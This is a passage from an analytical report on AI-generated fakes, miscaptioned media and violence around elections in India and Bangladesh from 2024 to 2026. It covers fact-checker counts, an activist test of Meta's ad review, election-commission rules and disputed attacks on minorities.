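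The unit had some effect on the supply of fakes by reporting cases to ElevenLabs, which sells voice-cloning software and banned a series of users. Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that misuse of the software had dropped when ElevenLabs began charging about a dollar a month. The price was trivial, but paying tied each user to an identifiable account.

### Greetings and speeches that candidates approved

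Candidates themselves wanted much of the AI-generated media in the campaign. The Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* lists addresses in several languages, personalized video messages and lifelike videos of dead leaders. Daepp and colleagues interviewed 37 people in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai in June 2024, just after the voting, and learned that some campaign teams had commissioned religious greetings in a candidate's cloned voice and had speeches dubbed into voters' languages. Other teams used AI to tailor videos to the caste and occupation of their audience.

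The researchers sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether the maker hid the use of AI and whether the portrayal flattered or attacked its subject. They reserve "deepfake" for hidden attacks and call a greeting approved by the candidate an "auth fake", short for authorized. A voter who received one might well have thought that the candidate had recorded it, but the candidate had at least approved the words. There is no documented case from India in 2024 of approved clones helping a forger, as Imran Khan's did in Pakistan.

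Professionals had reasons to avoid hostile fakes. One influencer became more careful about facts after being arrested. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI video company, at first turned away political clients because deepfakes had a bad reputation, and later added a visible watermark to his work. But people who talk to researchers under their own names are the most likely to behave well, or to say they do. Daepp and colleagues acknowledge that fear of prosecution or a ruined reputation restrains anonymous accounts much less.

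### A spliced speech and two film stars

The fake that led to the most prominent arrest was an ordinary edit. India reserves a share of government jobs and college places for historically disadvantaged groups, and many voters feared that the BJP would end this if it won by a large enough margin. In late April a clip appeared to show Home Minister Amit Shah promising to do so. Fact-checkers at Alt News noticed a television channel's logo in the clip and found the original on the channel's YouTube page (*Amit Shah did not say BJP would end SC, ST, OBC reservation*). BOOM, another fact-checker, received the clip on its helpline and traced it the same way. In the original, recorded a year earlier in the southern state of Telangana, Shah promised to abolish the reservation for Muslims there and give their share to the other groups.

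The BJP said the clip had "the potential to cause large scale violence", according to The Free Press Journal's *Fake video of Amit Shah on abolishing caste-based reservation goes viral*. No violence over it is documented. The accurate version could also have caused anger, since in it the home minister promised to take a benefit away from Muslims.

Police opened a case on April 28 for offenses that included forgery and promoting enmity between groups, according to The Tribune's *Delhi Police call Reddy over Shah fake video*. They asked X and Facebook who had posted the clip, and summoned Revanth Reddy, the chief minister of Telangana and a member of the opposition Congress party. The following Friday they detained Arun Reddy, the party's social media chief, according to AFP's *India's Congress official arrested over alleged doctored video of Modi's ally*. A Delhi court had granted him bail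 by May 13. In all, police arrested nine people over fake clips of Shah and another senior Modi aide, according to China Daily (2024).

Opposition politicians accused the government of using criminal cases to weaken its rivals. Delhi's police had an obvious conflict of interest in acting over a clip of Shah because, unlike state police, they answer to the home ministry, which he headed. Police in opposition-run West Bengal also acted over a clip of the politician in charge of them, chief minister Mamata Banerjee. They opened an investigation into an AI video of her dancing on a stage, saying it could "affect law and order". Modi had shared a matching video of himself and called it "truly a delight", according to Reuters' *Dance videos of Modi, rival turn up AI heat in India election*.

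Many reports called the Shah clip a deepfake. OECD's *Delhi court grants bail in Amit Shah deepfake video case* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, repeats the word from newspaper headlines. Anyone counting deepfakes from this database would include the clip, even though ordinary video software could produce the edit.

The main election deepfakes showed two film stars, Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh. In clips of 30 and 41 seconds, they seemed to say that Modi had broken his promises and failed on the economy, according to Reuters' *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries of AI meddling in India election* (2024). Both clips ended with the Congress party's symbol and slogan. They drew more than half a million views in about a week, Tabla reports. That is a lot for a forgery but small in an electorate of nearly a billion, and there is no measure of whether the clips changed any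 votes. They were also unlikely to trigger a mob, because they attacked a politician's record and did not accuse a community.

Mislabeled footage of Mallikarjun Kharge, the president of Congress, was more dangerous in that respect. In it he appeared to say his party would take Hindus' wealth and give it to Muslims. The footage had only 43,000 views, according to Context.

### Fourteen approved ads

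Ekō's *As India election underway, Meta approves series of violent, inflammatory, Islamophobic AI-generated ads* (2024) describes a test of Facebook's defenses. The campaign group and its partner, India Civil Watch International, wrote 22 ads based on hate speech and false stories already common in India. Some called for people to burn Muslims, one called for the execution of an opposition leader, and two claimed that someone was destroying voting machines and urged an uprising. Another copied the message of the fake Shah clip. Each ad included a picture made with a widely available AI image generator, such as an image of a burning place of worship.

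The activists submitted the ads from May 8 to 13, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Kannada, using new Facebook accounts set up outside India. The ads targeted districts about to enter the 48-hour "silence period" before polling, when campaign advertising is illegal. Meta approved 14 within 24 hours. The activists withdrew the ads before anyone could see them.

Meta rejected eight of the 22 ads, but only five for hate speech or violence. It rejected the other three because they might count as political ads, which only advertisers who have confirmed their identity may run. After changing a few words or generating a new image, the activists won approval in less than 12 hours for a rejected ad that called for burning Muslims' places of worship.

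In a written reply, Meta asked the activists for details of the ads, said it removes content that breaks its rules regardless of how it was made, and pointed out that advertisers must disclose realistic AI images in political ads. It also told Storyboard18 (*Meta approved political ads inciting violence in India*) that it reviews ads before and after they go live, and that it could not comment on these ads because the people who placed them had deleted them immediately.

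The point about later review is fair, since the test could not show how long the ads would have stayed up once published. But the activists could hardly have found out without showing voters calls for murder. The disclosure rule is a weaker defense, because someone prepared to incite a massacre will not disclose that a picture is synthetic.

The test does not show whether the synthetic images made any ad harder to catch, because the activists did not submit the same texts with ordinary photographs. The text alone should have been enough for Meta to reject the ads. The test was also small, and the group that ran it campaigns against Meta and chose the ads itself.

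Even so, the result is discouraging, because paid ads should be the easiest content to screen. Meta reviews each ad before publication and knows which account is paying, whereas ordinary posts appear immediately. Software's weakness at this task may partly explain the result. When Nemani and Garimella compared AI models' labels with those of local people, the models scored 0.67 for recognizing political content, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.29 for hateful content and 0.26 for misleading claims. They did not test Meta's own systems, and the local people often disagreed with one another. But software this inaccurate is not enough on its own to screen an ad about burning people.

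### Three hours for a post, a month for a speech

On May 6, the day before the third phase of voting, the Election Commission of India told parties to stop publishing deepfakes and other plainly false material (*ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms*, 2024). Parties had to remove such content within three hours of being notified, warn the member responsible, and report unlawful posts and fake accounts to the platforms. The order did not ban parties from using AI. It came a week after a BJP delegation asked for urgent measures on deepfakes, according to BOOM's *ECI Cracks Down On Deepfakes, Sets 3-Hour Deadline For Fake Content Removal*.

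A fixed deadline was an improvement on a vague duty to behave responsibly, and the order rightly covered false material of any kind. But it bound only parties, and much of the worst material comes from accounts that no party admits to owning. The commission cited existing laws and announced no new penalty. Platforms could already remove material without the order. Deccan Herald's *Remove fake content within 3 hours, EC tells political parties* (2024) reports that the clips of Shah, Khan and Singh had come down before it was issued, along with one of the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi.

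In Melo and colleagues' simulation, a WhatsApp message reached most users of Indian groups in little more than three hours. A party that deleted a post on time would have met its duty while copies continued to spread in groups that neither it nor the commission could see. There is no public measure of how often parties complied, so the order's effects on the spread of fakes and on violence are unknown.

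On April 2 the commission had also opened a "Myth vs Reality Register", a public website that listed false claims about the election with the facts, according to Nagaland Tribune's *Election Commission launches 'Myth vs Reality Register' to proactively combat mis-information* (2024). The register suits stories about voting machines or names missing from the voter list, where the commission knows the answer. It doesn't help with a claim that one community has attacked another, and it only helps people who visit the site.

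The commission was much slower with politicians' own speeches. At a rally in Rajasthan on April 21, Modi said Congress would give people's wealth to "infiltrators" and to those with more children, which listeners widely took to mean Muslims. Opposition parties complained the next day. On April 25, the commission wrote to the BJP's president rather than to Modi. It did not tell the party to keep its leading campaigners away from divisive religious speech until May 22, after five of the seven phases of voting. It also warned Congress about Congress's campaigners the same day.

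Most of the country had voted before the commission reached a decision on Modi's speech. Critics said the commission was strict with anonymous forgers and lenient with the prime minister, and the dates support them. The mislabeled Kharge footage made much the same claim about Congress as Modi's speech, and far fewer people saw it. The slower handling of the speech can be defended, because deciding whether a speech has broken the code of conduct requires a hearing, while a forged video is false whatever the speaker intended.

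### Violence in Manipur and West Bengal

After the voting, the Election Commission of India dedicated what it called "violence-free polls" to Mahatma Gandhi, according to a headline in its *Updates From ECI*. People did die, though the election was calm by Indian standards.

In the northeastern state of Manipur, fighting between the Meitei and Kuki communities had killed more than 200 people since May 2023. On the first day of voting, armed men opened fire near polling stations and crowds smashed voting machines, and the commission ordered a new vote at 11 stations. Hours after the second phase, militants killed two members of the central security forces. These attacks were part of a conflict in which both sides already had guns and had largely separated into different areas, so they could happen without a new rumor.

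False images had contributed to violence in Manipur before AI was involved. In the first days of the conflict, people shared a photograph of a woman murdered in Delhi and falsely claimed she was a Meitei victim of Kuki men. News reports linked the picture to a mob's assault on Kuki women soon afterward, which would put it at the second grade of evidence, "citation".

West Bengal has a long record of party workers killing their rivals, and the killings continued in 2024. A BJP worker was killed in an attack in Nandigram a few days before the area voted, and another was shot dead in Nadia district on the evening of June 1, after polls closed. Fearing reprisals, the Election Commission kept central forces in the state for about two weeks after the count. The known disputes in these cases were about local power and party loyalty, and the attackers generally knew whom they were attacking.

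Synthetic media came closest to this violence in a disputed video about Sandeshkhali, a group of islands in West Bengal where women had accused local leaders of the state's ruling party of sexual assault. In the video, which appeared in May, a local BJP official seemed to say that his party had staged the accusations. He said someone had used AI to alter his voice, and asked federal investigators to look into it. The video was either a deepfake or an example of the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss real recordings as fake, and most voters had no way to tell which.

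In another case the AI image came after the attack. On June 9 gunmen killed nine people on a bus carrying Hindu pilgrims in Reasi, in Jammu. Indians then adapted an AI-made image about the war in Gaza, which had spread worldwide with the slogan "All eyes on Rafah", to refer to Reasi. Daepp and colleagues cite it as an example of AI content tailored to a particular audience. The image drew attention to a real attack, and there is no sign that it led to more deaths.

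No documented evidence links synthetic media to any killing or riot during this election, even at the lowest grade, which requires only that the media circulated beforehand. Researchers cannot see most private groups, so a local clip could have gone unnoticed. But police and politicians were eager to blame fakes that spring. They opened cases within days, warned of mass violence over a spliced speech and treated a fake video of a chief minister dancing as a threat to public order. If a deepfake had preceded a killing, one of them would very probably have said so.

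## Bangladesh from the 2024 uprising to the 2026 election

Sheikh Hasina's government fell seven months after winning the boycotted election of January 2024. That July, students protesting against quotas in government jobs clashed with police and Awami League supporters, and the government cut off the country's internet, starting with mobile data. The state minister for telecommunications, Zunaid Ahmed Palak, justified the mobile cutoff by citing rumors on social media. Broadband followed on the night of July 18, and Palak blamed a fire at a data center. After the government fell, a ministry inquiry found that Palak had ordered the shutdown. Home connections began to return after five days and mobile data after ten.

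The blackout did not stop the violence. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died between July 1 and August 15, most of them killed by the security forces. Like Pakistan's polling-day outage, the blackout covered the whole country, so there were no connected districts where violence could be measured for comparison. It also made the killings harder to document at the time. Footage of the shootings spread once connections returned, and the protesters soon went from demanding quota reform to demanding Hasina's resignation. She fled to India on August 5.

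### Real attacks and recycled footage

Police officers went on strike and left the streets because they feared revenge for the shootings, according to GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology. Crowds then attacked the homes of Awami League members and of Hindus, who many Bangladeshis assume vote for the party. DW's *Fact check* (2024) cites reports of attacks on Hindu temples in Natore, Dhaka, Patuakhali and Jessore in the first two days. Global Voices' *How online disinformation fuels religious, ethnic and sociopolitical tensions* (2024) reports that arsonists also attacked churches and the mosques of the Ahmadiyya, a small sect many other Muslims regard as heretical.

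Accounts on X, many of them Indian, meanwhile posted false evidence of attacks. According to The Daily Star's *Attacks on minorities*, the Indian channel Sudarshan News also carried one widely shared video of a burning market, which dated from July 11, almost four weeks before Hasina fell. A photograph said to show the rape of a Hindu woman in Bangladesh came from a 2021 case in Bangalore, India. Some of these posts used the hashtag #AllEyesOnBangladeshiHindus, modeled on "All Eyes on Rafah", a slogan Indians had adapted for the Reasi attack two months earlier.

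These were miscaptioned images like those that circulated in Muzaffarnagar in 2013, and making them did not require AI. Fact-checkers could find the originals, but Meta was the only large platform that worked with fact-checkers in an organized way, through three accredited partners in Bangladesh. X and YouTube had no similar program.

### How many attacks, and why

Two groups that represent minorities, the Bangladesh Hindu Buddhist Christian Unity Council and the Puja Udjapan Parishad, which organizes Hindu festivals, made the first count of attacks on minorities. They recorded 205 incidents in 52 of the country's 64 districts. The council later raised its figure to about 2,000 for August 4 to 20. Its local branches could hear about attacks that nobody reported to the police, who were absent. But the council tended to treat any attack on a minority family as communal, and critics consider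 it close to the Awami League.

Police under Muhammad Yunus's interim government then reviewed 1,769 of the council's allegations. They classified 1,234 of the attacks as political and 20 as communal, dismissed 161 claims as false, and had not settled the rest. The police judged the motive in each case while their own government was trying to rebut Indian accusations.

Both labels can fit the same attack. A crowd may burn a Hindu shopkeeper's house because he campaigned for the Awami League, or because it assumes that all Hindus support the party. The UN investigators interviewed more than 230 people about the uprising and its aftermath. They gave no total for attacks on minorities, but found a mix of motives, including religious hostility, political revenge, land disputes and personal quarrels. The interim government had invited them, but they had less at stake than the council or the police.

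In the most useful count, reporters at Prothom Alo, one of the country's largest newspapers, found that attackers had damaged 1,068 minority-owned homes and businesses between August 5 and 20, and that the owners of 506 had ties to the Awami League. The owners of more than half the properties therefore had no known ties to the party, which is hard to reconcile with the police view that almost none of the attacks were communal. Looters may have chosen some of these targets because nobody was guarding them.

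In another count, published in January 2026, police classified 12% of the 645 incidents involving members of minorities in 2025 as sectarian, or more than 70 incidents, according to The Star's *'Flood' of disinformation ahead of Bangladesh election*. The percentage is low partly because the total includes every incident police recorded with a minority victim.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American think tank, tracked more than 700,000 posts on X between August 2024 and January 2026 that alleged a "Hindu genocide" in Bangladesh. This is the largest number in circulation, but it measures how widely people repeated the accusation, not how many attacks took place. More than 170,000 accounts wrote the posts, and the center traced over 90% of the content to India. The center specializes in Hindu nationalist hate speech, so it knows these networks well but also looks at the subject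 from one side. Some of the posts probably concerned real crimes, but there was no genocide by anyone's count, including the Unity Council's. The center's head calls the campaign coordinated, but there is no evidence that the Indian government organized it.

### Three attacks in December 2025

On December 12, 2025, the day after the Election Commission announced the election date, a gunman shot Sharif Osman Hadi in Dhaka. Hadi led Inqilab Moncho, a group that came out of the uprising. He was a prominent critic of India and the Awami League and planned to run for parliament. Investigators charged 17 people and said some of them had links to the Awami League, according to Chatham House's *Bangladesh election reveals a transformed political landscape* (2026). Hadi's supporters also accused India, which denied any involvement.

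AI-made images of the case appeared within two days. One showed Hadi opening his eyes in his hospital bed. Another seemed to show Shadik Kayem, vice-president of the Dhaka University student union, drinking tea with the alleged gunman, according to Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026). FactWatch found that the image of Kayem was synthetic. It could have put him in serious danger, because it placed him beside a suspected killer while crowds were looking for someone to blame. No attack on him is known.

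Hadi died on December 18, and that night mobs set fire to the offices of The Daily Star and Prothom Alo. The fires endangered the lives of at least 29 journalists, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Bangladesh 2026 Final Report* (2026). For months, people on social media had called the papers "Indian agents" and urged others to burn their offices. An investigation by The Daily Star and Dismislab found a direct link between this incitement and the attacks, which meets the second grade of evidence, citation. Although The Daily Star was investigating an attack on itself, Dismislab was not a target, and the threats were public. AI has no known role in the threats. Debunking a picture would not have changed much either, since fact-checkers can hardly disprove an insult like "Indian agent".

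A mob in Mymensingh lynched Dipu Chandra Das the same night. An officer of the Rapid Action Battalion, an elite police unit, said investigators had found nothing against religion that Das had written on Facebook. The authorities arrested at least ten people within days. People had already been posting old videos as proof of attacks on Hindus, but the footage of this killing was genuine. It spread in India, where Hindu groups protested outside Bangladesh's diplomatic missions.

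### Meta's answer to Amnesty

In March 2026 Amnesty International warned that Meta's delays in removing harmful posts risked more violence in Bangladesh. It cited the attacks on the newspapers and reports that Bangladeshi authorities had warned Meta that it was slow to act on posts calling for violence. It also argued that Facebook increases the danger by recommending whatever people react to. Amnesty had written to Meta on February 10 to ask how it assessed the risk to minorities and whether it had found harmful content coming from abroad. Meta replied that it could not answer within Amnesty's two-week deadline.

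The warning is plausible, but Amnesty did not measure any delay. It had asked Meta for figures that would have let it do so, such as the number of reports about posts targeting minorities, the action taken on them and the number of Bangla-speaking moderators. Amnesty sent its letter only two days before the vote, too late to affect how Meta handled the campaign.

The EU observers provide firmer evidence. They found more than 100 Facebook groups called "Protect Our Sisters", spread over nearly every district, which posted identical invented stories about Hindu and Christian men preying on Muslim women and called for "retaliation". The observers collected 170 posts by hand and classed about 94% as hate speech. Some posts published people's private details. Meta did not remove the groups. The sample was small and came from groups the observers had chosen because they looked dangerous, so it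 is weak evidence about Facebook as a whole. But the groups should have been easy for Meta to find, because they shared a name and posted the same stories.

Meta had no dedicated election center when the campaign began. It mostly responded to official removal requests and worked with its three fact-checking partners. Only TikTok had a formal agreement with the Election Commission.

### AI's share of the debunked items

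Bangladesh voted on February 12, 2026. The interim government had banned the Awami League's activities, so the main contest was between the BNP and the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami. The National Citizen Party (NCP), which some leaders of the uprising had founded, was allied with Jamaat.

Raso, of Dismislab, collected the 1,185 political falsehoods that nine fact-checking organizations had debunked between December 11 and February 20. Of these, 528 directly concerned the election. About 12% of the 528 used AI, and nearly seven in ten of those were videos. Forged photocards were more common, making up 54.5% of the cases. One carried Prothom Alo's design and claimed that a BNP student leader had threatened to kill Hindus in their homes if they didn't vote for the party. Another claimed that Jamaat's leader had threatened to send Hindus to India.

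FactWatch found a higher AI share, 16% of 94 cases, according to its research coordinator's Dhaka Tribune article *How disinformation engineered Bangladesh's electoral narrative* (2026). Claims invented without any source material made up 31%, old or out-of-context material 24% and fake photocards 21%.

These figures are about six and eight times the 1.9% that Rahman and colleagues found for the 2024 election, but the three counts are too different to show that AI's share grew that much.

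| | 2024 study | FactWatch, 2026 | Raso, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking organizations | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Items | 157 | 94 | 528 |
| End of period | Polling day | Five days later | Eight days later |
| What counted as AI | Deepfake videos | Any synthetic content | Anything AI made or altered |
| AI share | 1.9% | 16% | About 12% |

The definition probably matters most, because the 2024 study counted only deepfake videos and would have left out a synthetic picture such as the one of Kayem. The number of AI items that fact-checkers debunk also depends on whether they look for such items and have the tools to confirm them. The 2024 boycott also gave people less reason to make fakes, as Rahman and colleagues argued.

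The gap between the two 2026 figures means little. Sixteen percent of 94 is about 15 items, so choosing a few different items to check could have lowered that figure to 12%. FactWatch is also one of the nine organizations in Raso's data, so the two counts overlap.

AI-made material almost certainly became more common. Including BOOM's wider list of deepfakes from 2024 would have raised that year's share only to about 3%, and other evidence from 2026 also suggests an increase. AFP's fact-checkers documented hundreds of AI-generated political videos, few of them labeled. The EU observers found 173, with between 23 and 28 million views. More than half of these promoted Jamaat and about a fifth promoted the BNP, so much of the material was advertising that imitated ordinary voters. One video that Prothom Alo examined, which had nearly a million views, showed a woman with one arm saying that a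 party had cheated her over a disability card and that she would vote for another.

This probably didn't win many votes. Jamaat and the NCP together drew 129 million views online, compared with 13 million for the BNP, and Jamaat also had more AI videos, but the BNP won a large majority with 209 seats.

### The last 48 hours

Campaigning is illegal in Bangladesh for the 48 hours before polls open. In those two days fact-checkers debunked 95 false claims about the election, nearly 48 a day, compared with 11 or 12 a day during the official campaign. Only 11 of the political items they debunked in that time used AI. Raso suggests that people preferred short claims about withdrawals, cancellations and disrupted voting because these are faster to produce.

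AI-made fakes still increased in those two days, though more slowly than other false claims. Fact-checkers found them at more than twice the usual rate of two a day. Raso also reports that 88% of the political claims from that period concerned the election, which implies a total of about 108. The 11 AI items were about 10% of that total, not far below AI's 13% share of all 1,185 items. The real number of AI fakes may have been higher, because a busy fact-checker can disprove a forged photocard with one phone call, while a suspicious video takes longer.

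The content was mostly familiar. *Night of rumours*, by ASM Ferdous Rahman, describes false reports, some from verified Facebook pages, that candidates had withdrawn in at least seven constituencies. In Narayanganj-2, an AI-generated video showed the independent Ataur Rahman Khan Angur withdrawing in favor of the BNP's candidate. Forgers had used the same tactic against two candidates in 2024. A later post claimed that the BNP's candidate had withdrawn in favor of Angur. Candidates responded by going live on Facebook, which worked as a correction because their followers could see and hear them.

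Other posts reported violence or fraud at polling stations. Someone shared a four-year-old video, with a loudspeaker announcement, as a current attack on a polling station in Cumilla. Footage of security forces practicing for the election was presented as the theft of ballot boxes. Posts accused both main parties of stuffing ballots at the same school in Old Dhaka. Claims like these could have drawn angry supporters to a polling station, whereas a false report that a candidate has withdrawn mostly confuses voters.

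### Violence between parties

ACLED's *Bangladesh heads toward a landmark election amid rising political violence* (2026) counts at least 18 people killed in about 80 acts of violence between party groups from December 11 to early February, already more than in the whole period before the 2024 vote. Chatham House reports at least 16 activists killed. The interim government, which had the clearest interest in a low number, reported only five deaths connected to political activity up to polling day. The EU observers confirmed 56 physical clashes in 27 districts, with at least 200 people injured, but didn't make their own count of deaths.

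Most of the violence was between supporters of the BNP and Jamaat, and nearly 20% of the violence ACLED recorded was between factions of the BNP. Attackers used guns in at least nine cases, and ACLED thinks many of the weapons came from police armories that crowds had looted during the uprising. The fights were mostly over territory and nominations, and no documented evidence links any of the deaths to a clip.

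ACLED also found that vigilante violence increased during the interim period, which it attributes to distrust of the police and courts. This is more worrying where rumors are concerned, because a mob that doesn't expect the police to act can use that to justify punishing an accused person itself.

Many members of minorities feared a repeat of the August 2024 attacks around the vote. The attacks did not recur, even though posts about Hindus threatening Muslim women were circulating in almost every district. Two likely reasons are that the police were on the streets this time and that the losing parties broadly accepted the result. Online threats were at least as bad in early 2026 as in 2024, so they cannot by themselves explain why widespread attacks occurred only in 2024.

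### The ban on AI fakes, the special unit and the fact-checkers

A 2025 amendment to the main election law, Article 73A, made it an offense to create or share false or misleading content, including AI-made content, in order to harm a candidate or influence the result. It also covered bots and fake accounts. The law rightly applied to deception by any method, but it was hard to enforce. It put no duties on platforms and left cases to the Election Commission's 300 one-judge inquiry committees, which had no technical means of finding out who had made a video.

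The committees investigated 595 cases, most of them for breaches of campaign rules such as early canvassing, and fined 294 people. But in mid-January, less than four weeks before the election, Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act* found no report of action against anyone over AI content. A video of a man in army uniform supporting one party had passed a million views and was still online four days after the army had warned the public about such clips. According to Prothom Alo, the law covers "biased" and "offensive" content as well as false content, which could let officials use it against critics, as they had used the digital security laws.

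The government also set up a special unit to counter false content, along with a hotline and four email addresses for complaints. Nobody outside the government can judge how well these worked. A 2025 ordinance requires officials to publish what they have had blocked or removed and to get a tribunal's approval within three days. The EU observers found that the government published nothing about its removal requests during the campaign. The ordinance's safeguards are better than those in the earlier security laws, but officials have not put them into practice.

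Fact-checkers, the Election Commission and the government's press office also published corrections. On election day, three fact-checking groups published about 70 stories that reached about four million Facebook users. The EU observers also identified 23 viral incidents of divisive or false content, each with at least a million views in a day. They found that manipulated and sensational posts drew much more engagement than traditional news stories and consistently outpaced the fact-checkers. Nobody measured how many people who saw a false claim also saw its correction, or whether the correction changed what they did.

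The army was still warning about AI-made videos in December 2026, according to *Bangladesh Army warns of AI-generated disinformation spreading across social media* (2026). It advised people to look for mismatches between picture and sound, and to use detection tools if necessary. In 2024, mismatched lips showed that a video of Abdullah Nahid Nigar was fake. This advice is much less useful against good synthetic video from late 2026, and a viewer who finds no mistake may wrongly conclude that the clip is real.

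Videos that platforms remove can reappear. In May 2026, after the state election in West Bengal, a 35-second video that Facebook had already taken down resurfaced on a Bangladeshi account. In it, a man threatened Bangladesh's Hindus with forced conversion if anyone persecuted one more Muslim in India. Md. Touhidul Islam of Dismislab found that people had recaptioned the clip to provoke both Hindus and Muslims. Matching software should be able to catch exact copies of removed videos.

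### Two hundred houses in Narail

On the evening of November 18, 2026, attackers killed two local leaders of the BNP, by then the governing party, at a procession in Bendarchar, a village in the southwestern district of Narail. Police blamed Awami League activists. A senior BNP official visited the graves on November 20, and that afternoon a crowd looted and burned houses in the village. A police statement said that relatives of the dead men and others had attacked the homes of Awami League members, according to *BNP rejects claims of Hindu homes torched after killings in Kalia* (2026).

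Officials disagreed about the damage. A fire officer counted more than 50 burned structures belonging to 20 to 25 households, while the local administrator said attackers had vandalized 15 to 20 houses and burned several structures, according to *Dozens of homes, shops torched amid tensions in Narail's Kalia* (2026). Part of the difference comes from whether officials counted structures or households, since one family may own several buildings. Reporters from three news organizations put the number of damaged houses at 60 to 70.

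Posts online put the number of houses attacked in Narail at 200, and many said that the houses belonged to Hindus. *How political attacks in Narail portrayed as widespread communal violence* (Abrar and Islam, 2026) traced the claim through 1,130 posts on Facebook, X and YouTube and 24 news articles, most of them Indian. The earliest post it found appeared at 7:34 p.m., almost three hours after the attack began. Its author, who claimed to be an Awami League member, wrote that attackers had looted and burned more than 200 homes. Five seconds later, a former organizer of the party's student wing posted that the victims included Hindus. The figure 200 appeared in 527 posts, 158 of which said that all the houses were Hindu homes. One YouTube channel, opened the month before, claimed that there were 1,153 burned bodies.

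Bendarchar has no Hindu residents, according to Prothom Alo, and attackers left the neighboring Hindu village of Benda alone. The one damaged Hindu-owned house that reporters identified was some distance away and belonged to the general secretary of the local Awami League. The evidence favors a political reprisal, though several of the families who lost homes said they had nothing to do with politics. The Awami League's *Fire in Narail, Denial in Dhaka* itself describes the events as attacks on the homes of the party's leaders.

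The story spread further when it reached India. Accounts located there made up 13% of those that Abrar and Islam examined, but drew 42% of the Facebook interactions and 56% of the YouTube views. Indian news outlets had reported it by the morning of November 21, and demonstrations abroad followed. The false claims could not have caused the arson, because they came after it. They could have provoked revenge attacks on Muslims in India or a second attack in Bangladesh, but neither is documented.

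AI would have added little here, since the main falsehood was a number that anyone could type. The denials were also careless. The BNP called reports of burned Hindu homes "false and baseless", and police denied any attack on a Hindu home, although one had burned. People spreading the rumor could then use that real case to discredit the correction. Three days later the prime minister's information adviser, Zahed Ur Rahman, responded more carefully. He blamed an Indian disinformation campaign but confirmed the attacks on Awami League supporters' homes and promised to treat each one as a crime, according to *নড়াইলের ঘটনা নিয়ে ভারতে অপতথ্য ছড়ানো হচ্ছে* (2026).

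Abrar and Islam quote an expert who fears that repeated exaggeration will lead people to dismiss genuine reports of violence against minorities. This resembles the liar's dividend, except that inflated numbers would be enough to cause it, without any fakes. People who remember the claim about 200 houses may be slower to believe the next report of a case like Das's.

The police were better able to prevent the arson than the rumor. A reprisal was easy to foresee after a double killing, and they had two days to guard the village. Firefighters got their first reports at about 4 p.m., but trees across the roads kept them out until around 8 p.m., by which time most of the fires had died down.

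## India in 2025 and 2026: labeling rules, police cases and the Ujjain clash

In 2025 the Indian fact-checking site Alt News debunked 39 AI-generated images and videos, up from seven in 2024. The Election Commission then tightened its rules on labeling such material in campaigns, and the national government gave platforms three hours to remove unlawful posts. Police opened cases over fakes of politicians and officers. In September 2026 police also blamed AI images for a clash over a mosque in Ujjain.

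### What the fact-checkers' numbers measure

Alt News' *Year in review* (2026) reports that in ten of the 39 cases, parties, politicians or news organizations had shared the fake as real. The rise is too large to be chance, but as in Bangladesh, part of it may come from fact-checkers looking harder for AI.

The tools got easier to use. One viral fake showed the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi with a supposed girlfriend. Alt News concluded that its maker had started from a photograph taken in the early 2000s, and Alt News then produced a similar picture from the same photograph. Gandhi had aged in the fake but the woman had not, probably because no recent pictures of her were public.

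A video that BJP supporters shared in December 2025 was closer to the rumors that come before riots. It seemed to show a Muslim man cooking with water from a drain, and they added abusive remarks about Muslims. Many viewers believed it. Like the meat in a temple that Brass described, the video offered apparent proof that one community was defiling another's food or places, and its maker needed no real incident to film.

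None of this measures how many people saw AI-made material. The WhatsApp messages that Nemani and Garimella collected date from 2024, so they cannot be used to measure growth. In 2023, Garimella found that about 0.5% of viral messages were AI-made. If that share had since risen fivefold, as Alt News's count of debunked items did, it would still be under 3%. The two numbers need not move together, but AI-made material could still be a small part of what people forward despite the rise in debunked items.

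Television may matter more than the number of fakes. Nemani and Garimella compared WhatsApp messages with prime-time coverage by five leading news anchors and found that messages echoing a television story were far more likely to go viral, though they caution that this does not show which influenced the other. In December 2025 India Today, Hindustan Times, ABP News and several other outlets ran reports on a doctored interview in which Imran Khan's sister seemed to call Pakistan's army chief a "radicalised Islamist", giving it a larger audience than few fakes could reach on their own.

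Officials expect far more fake videos in 2027, when seven states vote. The Sentinel's *Deepfake Scare* (2026) quotes an unnamed official who said hostile groups normally release five to ten fake videos of politicians a day and would aim for 100 to 150 as the elections approached, partly to overwhelm fact-checkers. The officials offered no data for this forecast, and their agencies benefit from alarm. Even a tenth of that volume would be too much for fact-checkers, who needed nearly three days per claim in 2021.

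### Party videos about Muslims

Bihar held its state election in November 2025, and Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu and West Bengal voted in the spring of 2026. Some of the most provocative AI videos of that period came openly from a party. On September 15, 2025, the BJP's Assam branch posted a 31-second AI video of "Assam without BJP" on X. It showed Muslim "infiltrators" taking government land, men in skullcaps cutting up beef by the roadside, and Muslims filling the airport, the zoo and the tea estates. It ended by warning that the state would become 90% Muslim and telling people to choose their vote carefully. The video had about 5 million views, according to Alt News, when the branch deleted it after widespread criticism and police cases.

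The party's branches in West Bengal and Delhi posted similar videos in December in connection with the Special Intensive Revision, the Election Commission's re-verification of the voter rolls. In one video, two popular characters from Bengali fiction walked through a Kolkata where every sign was in Urdu and everyone in the street was Muslim. Another compared Muslims to pests and showed a mosquito coil driving them away. In February 2026 the Assam branch posted and then deleted a clip in which the chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, appeared to shoot at pictures of Muslim men.

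Viewers knew these videos showed an imagined future, so fact-checkers had nothing to debunk. The videos contribute to grievance, the first of the five steps from rumor to attack, whereas a forged clip of a crime supplies the apparent proof.

The videos' wide reach also makes their effect on violence very hard to establish. A video with 5 million views has circulated before almost any later attack in Assam, so circulation, the first grade of evidence, is a weak sign that the video contributed. A real test would compare districts where many people saw the videos with similar districts where few did.

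West Bengal has a history of post-election violence. After the 2021 state election, violence against BJP workers was so serious that the Calcutta High Court gave the murder and rape cases to federal investigators. The BJP's state branch also presented a photograph of a living journalist as that of a murdered party worker. After the 2026 election, the clip of a man threatening Bangladesh's Hindus was likewise made deceptive by a new caption.

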